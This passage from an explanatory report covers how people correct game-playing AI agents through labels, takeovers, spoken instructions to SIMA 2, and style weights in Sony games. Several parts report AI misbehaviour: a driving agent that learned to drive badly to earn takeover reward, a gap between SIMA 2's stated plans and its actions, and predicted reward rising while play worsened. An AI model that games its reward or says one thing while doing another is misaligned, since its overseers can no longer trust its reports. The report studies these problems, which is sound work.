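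The agent then adjusts its action values until the labelled action leads every other action by a small margin:

loss = highest value of [Q(s,a) + margin] − Q(s, labelled action)

The margin is 0 for the labelled action and 0.05 for every other action. In the lava maze, the agent's estimates were 0.9 for going right and 0.73 for going down. If the labeller chooses down, the loss is 0.9 + 0.05 − 0.73 = 0.22. Training lowers the estimate for right and raises the estimate for down until down leads by 0.05, which brings the loss to zero.

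The agent also trains on a proxy reward, which in Atari records only whether the score went up or down. This spreads the effect of each label to the moves that lead up to it, and can make up for some bad labels. In situations nobody has labelled, the agent uses the choice of a recent version of itself as a provisional label, which makes training more stable.

Most of the tests used another trained agent as a simulated labeller, and it labelled at most 1% of the steps. The table gives average game scores, and the column for labels alone shows the better of two imitation methods.

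| Game | Labeller | Proxy reward alone | Labels alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |

The agent came to outperform its labeller in Seaquest, but in Alien the proxy reward added nothing to the better imitation method. The simulated labeller also had an advantage over a person. It always corrected the moment where it estimated that its own move would gain the most, and finding that moment is a large part of a labeller's work.

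In a small test, people supplied 500 labels each for Pong and a highway driving game. They read instructions and watched an example video, but didn't have to play. In Pong, the agent that learned from both sources won by about 8 points on average, while one that only imitated the labels lost by 11. On the highway, the agent learned to overtake at high speed, which it had never learned from the proxy reward, a penalty for crashing. It still crashed in 22% of its drives, compared with 41% for imitation alone.

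### Why an imitator's mistakes multiply

Recordings of good play contain few mistakes, so an agent that learns from them gets little practice in recovering. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can matter. Suppose an agent copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encountered. A game lasts T moves, and each bad move costs at most 1. The agent has T chances to make its first mistake. That mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it could play badly for the rest of the game, which is up to T moves. The expected extra cost can therefore be as high as

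T × ε × T = T²ε

If the agent makes one mistake in every 10,000 moves, the limit on the possible damage is 1 in a game of 100 moves and 100 in a game of 1,000, so making the game ten times longer raises the limit a hundredfold.

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to prevent this:

1. Train an agent to imitate recordings of the expert.
2. Let the agent play, and record the situations it gets into.
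3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new agent on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The agent then learns from the situations its own mistakes create. Apart from a constant, the extra damage is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on these situations and u is the most damage one mistake can do if the expert plays on afterwards. If u is 5, the same error rate gives 0.05 for 100 moves and 0.5 for 1,000, so damage grows only in proportion to the length of the game. But if the expert can't recover from a mistake, as in the lava maze, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, where it learned from a human, and in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

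The T² figure is a worst case, and later work has narrowed where it applies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses agents that learn from recordings with a logarithmic loss, which penalises an agent heavily for giving the expert's move a very low probability. If the expert always makes the same move in the same situation, the paper's limit on how far the agent's games differ from the expert's depends on the number of recorded games, but not directly on their length. Plain imitation can therefore work better than the older result suggests, though human players are rarely that consistent.

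In the simplest form of DAgger, the agent keeps control and the expert only labels the situations it encounters, much as the labellers did for Jiang and colleagues. But labelling every situation is tedious, and in driving, it is hard to choose a steering angle without feeling the car respond. HG-DAgger, the robotics method described earlier, lets the person take control when they think it necessary and learns from what they do.

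### The co-pilot in the Playhouse

In some Playhouse games, a second person, the *co-pilot*, saw what the agent saw. When the agent clearly failed, the co-pilot took control of its character, finished the task and handed control back. During the takeover, the system blocked the agent's own movements and speech and fed it the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own. When the agent resumed play, its memory of the game therefore matched what had happened.

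These games gave the raters recordings of mistakes followed directly by their corrections, which they marked along with the others. The takeovers also showed where the agent was weakest, and the team used them to find difficult situations for its tests. The paper describes the agent as imitating only games between two humans, so the co-pilots' moves seem to have influenced it only through the reward model. The team did not report training an agent without the co-pilot games, so it is unclear how much the takeovers contributed to the 89% success rate.

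### Learning to drive from takeovers

Driving experiments give a better idea of what takeovers can teach. In 2023, Peng, Mo and colleagues, in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, had people watch an agent learn to drive and take over with a keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel whenever they disliked what it was doing. At each step of a takeover, the system stores both the human's action and the one that the agent would have chosen. It then trains the action values towards fixed targets:

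Q(s, human's action) = +1

Q(s, agent's action) = −1

The agent receives no reward from the game. It values moves outside the takeovers by the usual rule that a move is worth γ times the best value available afterwards. With γ = 0.9, a move that leads to a situation worth 1 is worth 0.9, and the move before it is worth 0.81. A few seconds of human driving can therefore affect how the agent values the moves leading up to them.

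Peng and colleagues tried giving the agent a reward of +1 for each step the human drove. The agent learned to drive badly, because this made the human take over and earned the agent more reward. The −1 for the agent's own action removes this incentive.

In Grand Theft Auto V, the agent learned to drive to a destination in 16 minutes. It received data such as positions and speeds instead of the picture on the screen. The human drove for about 1,200 of the 20,000 steps, or 40 seconds at 30 steps per second. A standard algorithm that learned from a hand-written reward needed 300,000 steps to do about as well. The researchers tested the agent on only one stretch of road that it had not trained on.

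A driving simulator called MetaDrive allowed a fuller comparison. The researchers tested the trained agents, without human help, on 50 new road scenes.

| How the agent learned | Steps driven by the human | Drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a recording of human driving | 30,000 | 7.3% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% |
| Proxy value propagation without the γ rule | 13,500 | 22.0% |
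| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 | 85.7% |

Some of these figures come from a single training run, but the gaps are large. HG-DAgger used the most human driving and did worst, so takeovers are not enough by themselves. It learns only from the human's driving, while proxy value propagation also uses the agent's. Takeovers also made training safer. The agent crashed about 77 times while learning, compared with more than 1,700 times for the standard algorithm.

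The human still worked hard, controlling the agent for 14,600 steps in a session of about an hour. At ten steps per second, that is about 24 minutes, so the person was sharing the controls more than supervising.

Takeovers can also work without a long period of training. *Towards Interactive Training of Non-Player Characters in Video Games* (Borovikov, Harder and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at the game company Electronic Arts that let a designer take control of a computer-controlled character in an unfinished shooting game. The model stores what the designer did in each kind of situation and repeats it when a similar situation comes up. The newest example takes precedence, so the designer can correct an earlier lesson immediately. After about 40 seconds of training, the character would approach and attack an enemy. The model could supply an action most of the time, which measures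 how often it recognised a situation rather than how well the character fought.

### What a takeover teaches, and what it demands

When a supervisor takes over after the agent makes a mistake, the game continues from that mistake and the agent can learn from the whole recovery. If the supervisor steers a skidding car back onto the road, for example, the agent gets a record of each move and how the game responded. This may also save the drive. A recording of the agent's play shows only what followed from the agent's own choice. A labeller can mark a better action for one moment, but nobody sees how the game would have responded or what the agent should have done next.

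But a supervisor who takes over must be able to play, and to start from a bad position with little warning. Peng and colleagues recruited five students who had driving licences and experience of video games, and each had to complete ten successful drives in every environment before the experiment began. Sessions lasted no more than an hour and were followed by at least three hours of rest.

The participants complained that an agent with some randomness in its steering was exhausting to watch and hard to correct. In another driving simulator, adding such randomness nearly doubled the amount of driving people did and cut the success rate from 73% to 20%.

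Supervisors must also stay attentive between takeovers. The method treats any driving they don't interrupt as acceptable, including mistakes they miss. A program that steps in by itself, such as UniIntervene, can do some of this monitoring, but it can also miss mistakes.

Poor play by the supervisor limits what the agent can learn. Borovikov and colleagues also tried their method on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. The human trainer had only average skill, and the agent learned to play far better than random but rarely completed a landing. Raters are less limited by their own skill, because they only have to recognise good play. The Playhouse agent became better at building towers than the human players. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, although hardly anyone could have controlled its joints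 well enough to demonstrate one.

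## Giving instructions in words: SIMA 2

A supervisor can correct an agent with a sentence such as "not that house, the red one." This tells the agent what to do instead, which a negative mark does not, and the supervisor doesn't have to take over and play the move themselves. It works only if the agent can connect the words to what is on the screen.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which was designed to follow instructions in many games rather than achieve high scores. The first version learned more than 600 skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder", according to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor. SIMA 1's vocabulary was limited to that of its training data, and it couldn't reply. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, further trained on gameplay, so it can discuss instructions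 as well as follow them.

### From a sentence to a key press

The SIMA Team's technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes an agent that receives video frames of the game but no coordinates or other hidden data. Its prompt contains the current instruction. The newest frame is periodically added to a history that also holds the user's earlier messages and the agent's own reasoning and replies. At each step, the model chooses which of these outputs to produce: private reasoning, dialogue for the user, and actions.

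Suppose the user types "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", one of the team's examples.

1. The sentence enters the prompt, together with recent frames that show a street.
2. The model reasons that a ripe tomato is red, and identifies the red house down the street on the right as the target.
3. It replies to the user and writes a short batch of actions as text. These might be a mouse movement that turns the view to the right, followed by the W key, which makes the character walk forward in many games.
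4. A program converts this text into key presses and mouse movements. The character starts walking, a new frame arrives, and the model writes the next batch.

The user can change the instruction while the agent is playing, and the agent's next batch of actions can then follow the new instruction. The SIMA Team used this in training, where a second Gemini model set practice tasks and could adjust them as the agent played.

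Users can also give instructions in French, German, Mandarin or emoji, although the gameplay data was in English. They can also draw on a picture of the game to mark a place, a path or an object, which could be a quick way to correct an agent when, for example, the right door is easier to circle than to describe.

Gemini does this poorly without the extra training. The unmodified Flash-Lite model, from which the team built SIMA 2, completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. But the extra training also weakened some of the model's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on science questions. The team considers these losses modest, but an agent may need some of that general ability to understand an unusual correction.

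### Learning from people who could only talk

Most of SIMA 2's training data consists of recordings of people playing, with text describing each task. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. In other sessions, a setter watched the game and gave a solver live instructions, much as in the Playhouse. Like a supervisor who never takes the controls, the setter could move the character only by telling the solver what to do.

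These sessions probably contain many corrections, because a setter who saw the solver going the wrong way could intervene only by speaking. But the SIMA Team cut most of its recordings into shorter segments with one instruction each. If a setter changed the task halfway through, the cut would fall where the solver switched tasks. The agent may therefore have had less practice at changing course than the full recordings could have given it.

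People don't normally write out their reasoning while they play, so the team selected a fairly small number of successful recordings and had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to fit what was happening on the screen. The team calls the result *bridge data*. It includes examples of recovering from errors, following several instructions in a row, and staying still after finishing a task.

The agent then practised by reinforcement learning. Each practice task had a starting point in a game, an instruction, and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. Contractors explored random situations in the games and suggested many of the tasks. The team dropped any task that a person couldn't complete within a time limit. The agent earned a reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about the game. Some tasks gave extra rewards intended to make the agent easier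 to control.

### How well it follows instructions

The SIMA Team judged success in three ways.

| Judge | Method | Where the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Game data | Checks the true state of the game, such as whether the agent has lifted a cube | Research environments and Minecraft |
| Screen-reading program | Looks for on-screen text or colours, and checks the agent's inputs | Eight commercial games |
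| People | Five people separately rate each video | Six commercial games |

The team collected five ratings because people don't always agree on whether a task succeeded. If each rater were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of the five would be right 94% of the time.

Some of the tests also check whether the agent stops when it has finished a task. In many tasks that use on-screen text, the text has to stay visible for several seconds, so an agent that opens the right menu by accident and immediately closes it fails. Other tasks limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. An agent that wanders off after each task is hard for a supervisor to direct through a series of them.

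The team also tested such series, giving the agent each new instruction after it completed the previous one. The agent had to complete them all, which is demanding because an agent that completes 80% of single tasks would complete a series of four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

On average, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games used for training, and nearly as often as people with experience of those games. However, the time limits made the people look worse than they were. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people failed because they weren't paying attention at the start, had a slow connection or struggled with the controls. When people did a series of instructions, they also had the whole list in advance, so that comparison isn't exact.

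SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at interacting with things and handling objects. It was weaker at gathering resources and at combat, which includes hunting. To catch a deer in the Viking game Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer escapes, it is hard to chase.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it hadn't trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, another Viking game. It beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. People who were new to these games completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks on their first attempts. But a person can learn how a game works within two or three tasks, so those figures apply only to the first few minutes of play.

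When people failed, it was more likely because they ran out of time, while agents tended to fail because they explored badly. A supervisor can easily help with bad exploration, for example by telling the agent where the campfire is.

### Redirecting the agent in the middle of a mistake

None of these tests measured whether a person can redirect SIMA 2 while it is making a mistake. In the series of tasks, the agent received each new instruction only after completing the previous task, so nobody corrected it when it went wrong. The results show that SIMA 2 can often start a new task after finishing one. To respond to a correction, it would also have to abandon what it was doing, perhaps in the middle of a fight or with the wrong menu open.

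The closest evidence comes from The Gunk, an adventure game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. A person guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a series of instructions. The agent climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of slime. It also worked out from on-screen text that it had to hold down the left mouse button to suck up the slime.

The SIMA Team did not report how many instructions this took, or how many were corrections. One instruction a minute, or 20 over the 20 minutes, would be light supervision, but with one every five seconds, or 240 in total, the person would almost be playing by remote control.

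Researchers could measure redirection directly by interrupting the agent at random moments with a conflicting instruction. They could record how long the agent takes to switch tasks, whether it completes the new one, and whether it later returns to the old one.

Speed would be an important part of such a test. According to *LOLPlay* (2026), which tests agents in the online battle game League of Legends, an enemy may have moved or the fight may be over by the time an agent acts. Speaking a correction adds to the delay. Gamer, an agent from the Chinese game company miHoYo, looks at the screen every 200 milliseconds and plans six short blocks of action each time. If a person takes two seconds to say "no, the other door", Gamer will do this ten times and go through 60 blocks of action before the sentence is finished. Spoken instructions are therefore better suited to choosing a destination than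 to stopping a single bad move.

### How long an instruction lasts

On its own, SIMA 2 generally follows its current instruction and takes little account of earlier ones. If a supervisor tells it to stay out of the water, it may walk back in once it has a new task. Its memory is short because it has to respond quickly. *ZETA* (2026), a paper on another game-playing agent, explains the same tradeoff between speed and memory. Processing the whole history of a game takes too long, but an agent that sees only the last few moments can lose information it needs for a long task.

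The SIMA Team tried to work around this by adding a slower supervisor model, Gemini Pro. At intervals, it reviewed the recent video, gave SIMA 2 instructions, and wrote itself a summary to read at the next review. In one demonstration, the user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." When the user told the agent to go right, it went left, and when told to close the inventory, the agent opened it. It kept following the rule through further instructions.

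This arrangement could make a correction last much longer, but one that has to go through Gemini Pro must wait until Gemini Pro's next review. The team showed selected examples and gave no success rate, so it isn't clear how reliably the agent would follow a rule over an hour of play. A developer could instead write a permanent rule into the prompt, and some agents have a style parameter that can make them more cautious throughout a game.

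A developer still has to retrain the agent to remove a mistake permanently. The SIMA Team showed one way to do this in ASKA without new human recordings. Gemini set the tasks and scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

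The original agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed them all and scored higher on average than experienced players. These scores need some caution because the agent learned from the same judge that measured its progress. The Atari agents showed that predicted reward can keep rising while actual play gets worse.

A separate test is more convincing. The team trained an agent on tasks that Gemini chose while the agent played, and a person then guided it through the early stages of ASKA. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Gemini could also choose tasks that targeted the agent's weaker skills, such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. A developer could presumably use the same process to train the agent on situations in which players often had to correct it, although the team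 did not try this.

### Asking first, and saying one thing while doing another

An instruction can be clear to the supervisor and ambiguous to the agent. If there are two red houses on the street, "go to the red house" doesn't identify either. The agent can guess or ask, and asking is worthwhile when

chance of guessing wrong × time lost by a wrong guess > time taken to ask

Suppose a wrong guess wastes 20 seconds and a question takes five. If the two houses are equally likely, guessing wastes an average of 10 seconds, so the agent should ask. If it is 90% sure, guessing wastes only two seconds on average, so it should go without asking. In a fight, the agent may not have time to ask, even when it is very unsure.

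SIMA 2 can ask clarifying questions, but the SIMA Team did not measure how often it asks when it should. The CoinRun agent that could request help usually did so too late, after it had passed the coin. Li, Guo and Yu (2025) built the StarBench benchmark from the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, partly to study when an agent should ask for guidance. They describe it as an open challenge for an agent to play from screenshots while deciding when to ask.

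Dialogue can also help the supervisor catch a misunderstanding early. If the agent says it is going to the house on the left, the supervisor can correct it before it gets there. In No Man's Sky, a user asked SIMA 2 to find out what some egg-shaped objects were made of. It confirmed the request, walked to one, read the text on the screen and reported that they were plants containing carbon.

But SIMA 2's reply doesn't prove that it has understood an instruction. It could answer "I'll go to the red house" and then walk to the blue one, because the same model generates the sentence and the key presses separately. Its training may even encourage misplaced confidence. In the bridge data, Gemini Pro wrote the dialogue for recordings in which the player had succeeded, so the agent saw many confident replies followed by success and probably few cases in which a player said one thing and did another.

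The later practice rewarded the agent for completing tasks and answering questions correctly. This encourages it to do what the user asked, but the team reported no separate check on whether it did what it said it would. A supervisor should therefore look at the screen when the agent says it is done, particularly since the team acknowledges that it is weak at checking whether it has reached a goal.

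### Other agents that take instructions

People were already correcting Nvidia's Voyager, a Minecraft agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4, in words in 2023. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* compares SIMA 2 with Voyager, which played by writing small programs and could not see the game. When Voyager tried to build something, a person could look at the result and describe what was wrong, and Voyager then revised its program. This feedback came between attempts, so it was too slow for correcting individual moves.

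Google DeepMind is now working with game studios on prototypes, and Moufarek and Bolton suggest that agents like SIMA could become companions for players or test unfinished games. They don't say whether players could redirect these companions during play. SIMA 2 accepts new instructions at any time, but Google DeepMind initially offered it only to a small group of academics and developers.

miHoYo published its work on Gamer in November 2026. The agent plays from screen images alone and has completed main quests and several mini-games in the company's own Honkai: Star Rail, as Sada (2026), in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games*, reports. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 hours of demonstrations from that game, according to NetEase's *米哈游发了个VLA论文* (2026), a Chinese news article. On 40 mini-game tasks that it had not trained on, it succeeded 49.7% of the time. The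 best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol, managed 17.1%.

Gamer receives a task in words, but neither article describes a player changing the task partway through. In principle, the agent should be able to handle such a change. It usually acts without reasoning first, but reasons at more length when its route fails or its goal changes. A new instruction would probably trigger this slower reasoning, so the agent might take longest to respond when the supervisor wants a quick change.

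NetEase reports that Gamer ran autonomously for more than 95% of a roughly 50-hour test. *Lumine* (2025) describes a similar agent from ByteDance that follows instructions in words and completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail without training on that game. Agents can now play for hours with little help, but these results don't show how well a player could interrupt one and send it somewhere else.

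Some games already let the player direct an AI character by voice. In Whispers From The Star, from a company led by miHoYo's founder Cai Haoyu, an astrophysics student called Stella is stranded on an alien planet. The player is her only contact and helps her survive by speaking, typing or using video, according to TechNode (2025). These conversations move the story forward, so the player can influence what she does. But Stella can wait for advice, while a teammate in a shooting game would have to understand a shouted command, drop what it was doing and respond before the situation changed.

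## Choosing a bot or a playing style: Horizon Forbidden West and Gran Turismo

A supervisor may approve of an agent's task but dislike how the agent does it. A racing agent might be fast enough but wear out its tyres too quickly, or a teammate might keep charging at enemies when the player wants to sneak past them. The supervisor can switch to another bot or change a style setting if the developer has provided one.

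### Why winning is not always the aim

Game companies often need agents that do something other than win. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) describes several that Electronic Arts built to help its designers. The paper distinguishes *skill*, how efficiently an agent completes its task, from *style*, how it engages with the game. An opponent with superhuman reactions is highly skilled, but players may find it unfair.

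| Purpose | What the bot should do | Problem with a bot that only tries to win |
|---|---|---|
| Beating strong players | Win | None |
| Playing like a person | Make the moves and mistakes that a person would | It plays too well, or in ways no person would |
| Finding bugs | Try unusual places and actions | It takes the quickest route and misses them |
| Testing difficulty | Progress like a typical player | It makes a hard game look easy |
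| Being a good partner | Do what the human player leaves undone | It competes with the player for the same job |

In one of the projects, designers wanted to know how a competent player would get through the first five minutes of a mobile game. The agents kept trying actions the game didn't allow at that moment, such as buying upgrades they couldn't afford. The designers wondered whether people had the same trouble, asked for more human feedback, and concluded that the game needed clearer visual cues. If a supervisor had vetoed the invalid moves, the designers might have missed the problem.

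In another project, Zhao and colleagues trained an agent as a teammate for a two-against-two ball game, rewarding it for goals and for winning the ball. When it trained beside a weak partner, it became an attacker and scored 54% of the goals in the match. They trained a second agent with the same reward, but with this attacker as its partner. The new agent mostly defended, won the ball back and passed it forward. An agent's style can therefore depend on its training partner as well as its reward, and someone choosing a teammate would need to know both.

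### Nine chess bots that imitate people

Chess programs have long been too strong for most people to enjoy playing against, so chess sites usually weaken them by limiting how many moves ahead they search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether a weakened program plays like a weaker person in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They gave programs positions from online games and counted how often each program chose the same move as the human player.

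They also built their own program, Maia, as a set of nine bots, one for each band of skill from a rating of about 1100 to about 1900. The average rating on the site they used was 1525. Each bot trained on 12 million games between people in its band. Maia learns to predict the next human move instead of the best one. It doesn't search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse.

| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
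|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 1 move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Even the weakest version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. It loses more games than the full program, but it doesn't make a beginner's mistakes. Each Maia bot best matched the moves of players at or somewhat above the level it had trained on. A Maia bot therefore gives more realistic practice against beginners than a weakened Stockfish, even if both lose equally often.

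Choosing the neighbouring Maia bot by mistake would matter little, since bots trained on players 200 rating points apart chose the same move up to 79% of the time. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate bots with a single network that takes the players' skill levels as an input.

### Four play-testers and a misleading name

Designers can also use a set of bots to see how different kinds of player would experience a level. Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, built four such bots, or *personas*, for a small dungeon game. The player has to reach the exit and can kill monsters, open treasure chests and drink potions on the way. Each persona simulates possible moves and scores the results. The Monster Killer uses this formula:

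score = 0.7 × share of monsters killed + 0.3 × closeness to the exit

One persona counts monsters and subtracts 5 if the hero dies. The Treasure Collector counts treasure instead of monsters, and the Completionist counts everything that a player can kill or collect. The Runner's score rewards only reaching the exit quickly. Each persona played 11 levels, 50 times each.

| Persona | Monsters killed | Treasure collected | Games in which it reached the exit |
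|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 46% | 10% | 100% |
| Monster Killer | 67% | 7% | 73% |
| Treasure Collector | 59% | 35% | 54% |
| Completionist | 66% | 10% | 100% |

The first three bots did roughly what their names suggest, but the Completionist left 90% of the treasure behind. Holmgård and colleagues think the scoring caused this. In a level with 20 things to kill or collect, each one adds 0.7/20 = 0.035 to the Completionist's score. In a level with five chests, each chest adds 0.7/5 = 0.14 to the Treasure Collector's score. The Completionist could easily score more by getting a little closer to the exit than by making a detour to another chest. A designer who chose this bot by name to check that players could reach every chest would have learned little.

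*Playtesting* (2021) points out that each persona also scores the game the same way from beginning to end, while a real player might start cautiously and become bolder.

### One policy with several styles

A developer can offer a choice of styles by training a separate bot for each, like the Maia bots, or by training one policy that takes the style as an extra input, like AlphaStar's. With separate bots, the developer can add or replace one without affecting the others, but has to train each of them, and a supervisor can't choose a style halfway between two bots. A single policy can use what it learns from one style in the others, and a supervisor can strengthen or weaken a style during play.

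*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) applied the single-policy design to two of Sony's commercial games. In Horizon Forbidden West, the heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like robots. She has a spear for close combat, several kinds of trap and six ranged weapons. Some ammunition has an elemental effect. For example, several hits with fire arrows can set a robot on fire.

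The agent's reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for the style:

r = r_task + Σ θᵢ r_styleᵢ

The task reward, r_task, increases when the agent damages the enemy and decreases when it dies. Each r_styleᵢ rewards one kind of behaviour, such as doing damage with the spear. The weight θᵢ, called a *style parameter*, sets how much that behaviour counts. (This θ is unrelated to the one in COACH.) A positive weight encourages the style, a negative one discourages it, and zero leaves the agent free to choose.

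The policy receives all the weights along with its observation of the game, so it can learn to act differently when they change. After training, the supervisor can change a weight and the policy will respond as it learned to, without anyone having to calculate rewards.

This example uses two styles and invented numbers to show how the weights affect the agent's choice. Suppose winning a fight is worth 100 points and the agent can choose one of three plans.

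| Plan | Chance of winning | Spear damage | Trap damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bow | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Spear | 60% | 80 | 0 |
| Traps | 85% | 0 | 70 |

The expected reward for a plan is

100 × chance of winning + θ_spear × spear damage + θ_trap × trap damage

which gives these totals for different weights:

| θ_spear | θ_trap | Bow | Spear | Traps | Plan with the most reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
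| 0 | 0 | 95 | 60 | 85 | Bow |
| 0.2 | 0 | 95 | 76 | 85 | Bow |
| 0.5 | 0 | 95 | 100 | 85 | Spear |
| 0 | 0.5 | 95 | 60 | 120 | Traps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 95 | 100 | 120 | Traps |

A spear weight of 0.2 has no effect, because the extra reward doesn't make up for the fights the agent would lose with the spear. At 0.5 the agent switches to the spear, and its chance of winning falls from 95% to 60%. If the supervisor asks for both styles equally, the agent uses traps, which earn more reward. In a real fight an agent can mix its weapons, so its behaviour can change more gradually as the weight rises.

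The developer also has to choose a sensible range for each weight. In Horizon, the highest weight for the Icestorm Boltblaster weapon was 100 times the highest weight for the Skykiller weapon. The agent already favoured the Skykiller when it had no style to follow, so it presumably needed much less encouragement.

### Practising one style at a time

Capobianco and colleagues wrote rewards for 18 playing styles. They used each recorded moment of a fight to train the agent in several styles, a technique called *task impersonation*. Otherwise, the agent would have learned only one style from each fight, the one it was trying to follow.

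Suppose the agent in the example has a spear weight of 0.5 and does 10 points of damage with the spear. It earns a style reward of 5. The same blow would have earned 10 with a spear weight of 1, lost 1 with a weight of −0.1, and earned 0 if the request had been for traps. The enemy machine would have reacted the same way each time, so a program can calculate these rewards afterwards without another fight. For each recorded moment, Capobianco and colleagues kept the original weights, drew four more sets at random and trained the agent on all five versions. Without the four extra versions, the agent won fewer fights against the two hardest machines and followed its styles less closely.

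The researchers also had to choose values for the 18 weights in each practice fight. In 87% of the fights, they chose one style, gave it a random weight and set the rest to zero, because with all 18 drawn at random the agent would have had to use the spear, set traps and fire six weapons at once. In another 10% they did draw every weight at random, and in the remaining 3% they set them all to zero.

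Results were much worse when they drew every weight at random in most fights. More surprisingly, results were also worse when they always gave the chosen style the same weight they would use in the test. Practising a style at different strengths seems to help the agent even when it will need only one strength.

Training the agent took about three days on one high-end graphics processor, with 100 copies of the game running for it to learn from. The agent received data from the game's software, such as the positions of enemies and the health of their parts, instead of the picture on the screen. Someone who buys the finished game therefore couldn't add such an agent without the developer's help.

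### What happened in 57,000 battles

The main test covered the 18 styles, a default with every weight at zero, and a "No Skykiller" style with a negative weight for that weapon. The agent fought 19 kinds of machine in three places. Capobianco and colleagues repeated the whole training five times and recorded ten fights for each combination:

20 styles × 19 enemies × 3 places × 5 training runs × 10 fights = 57,000 battles

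They set each requested style to about 95% of its strongest weight. The *style score* is the share of the agent's damage that it did in the requested way. For styles about removing parts from a machine, the score is the share of those parts that the agent removed.

| Requested style | Style score | Fights won |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 100% |
| Spear | 0.90 | 83% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 92% |
| One of the six ranged weapons | 0.98 to 1.00 | 88% to 99% |
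| One of the seven elemental effects | 0.41 to 0.85 | 94% to 99% |
| Removing one of three kinds of part | 0.37 to 0.60 | 94% to 97% |

The agent almost always used the weapon that the researchers requested. In the default style it did most of its damage with the Skykiller, but when the weight discouraged this, it switched to other weapons and still won 97% of its fights.

The elemental styles scored lower partly because the agent first had to put the machine into the right state, and damage counted only while that state lasted. These styles also didn't specify a weapon, and the policies from the five training runs chose different ones. The same request might therefore produce noticeably different play after retraining.

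A supervisor has to decide how much winning to give up for a playing style. As Capobianco and colleagues raised the weight for the spear, the agent's win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%. That is hard to reconcile with the 83% win rate in the main test, where the weight was already close to its maximum, so the 40% may come from harder opponents. Either way, a supervisor who sees the agent losing can lower the weight instead of abandoning the style.

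In a separate test of switching speed, the researchers changed the requested weapon when the machine had lost half its health. The agent selected the new weapon after an average of only 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds at five steps per second, even though it had to open a menu and point a joystick. It still won nearly all of these fights. The test covered only the six weapons, and a new elemental effect would probably take longer to appear because it needs several hits.

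Adding a person's reaction time, about half a second in the letter test, would bring the total to about 1.2 seconds. That is too slow to stop a single bad shot but fast enough to change the rest of a fight, and it is faster than speaking a sentence to an agent such as SIMA 2.

### Later pit stops in Gran Turismo

Sony's racing agent, GT Sophy, competes against players in Gran Turismo 7. Since March 2025, players have been able to choose its car models in Custom Race mode, according to Sony AI (2025). Capobianco and colleagues trained a version with style parameters for saving tyres and fuel. At the strongest settings, it could drive up to 60% further before a pit stop, but lost two to three seconds per lap.

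Whether that is worthwhile depends on the race. Suppose a set of tyres lasts 10 laps, a pit stop costs 25 seconds and the race is 11 laps long. Saving tyres as much as possible costs about 2.5 seconds per lap:

11 × 2.5 = 27.5 seconds

This is more than the pit stop would cost. But the tyres need to last only 10% longer, not 60%. If the time lost is proportional to the distance gained, a weaker setting would cost about 0.4 seconds per lap:

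11 × 0.4 = 4.4 seconds

The driver would then finish about 20 seconds sooner than with a pit stop. A supervisor who could only choose between a fast bot and a careful bot would not have had this setting. But the supervisor has to do the calculation, because the agent only follows the weight it receives.

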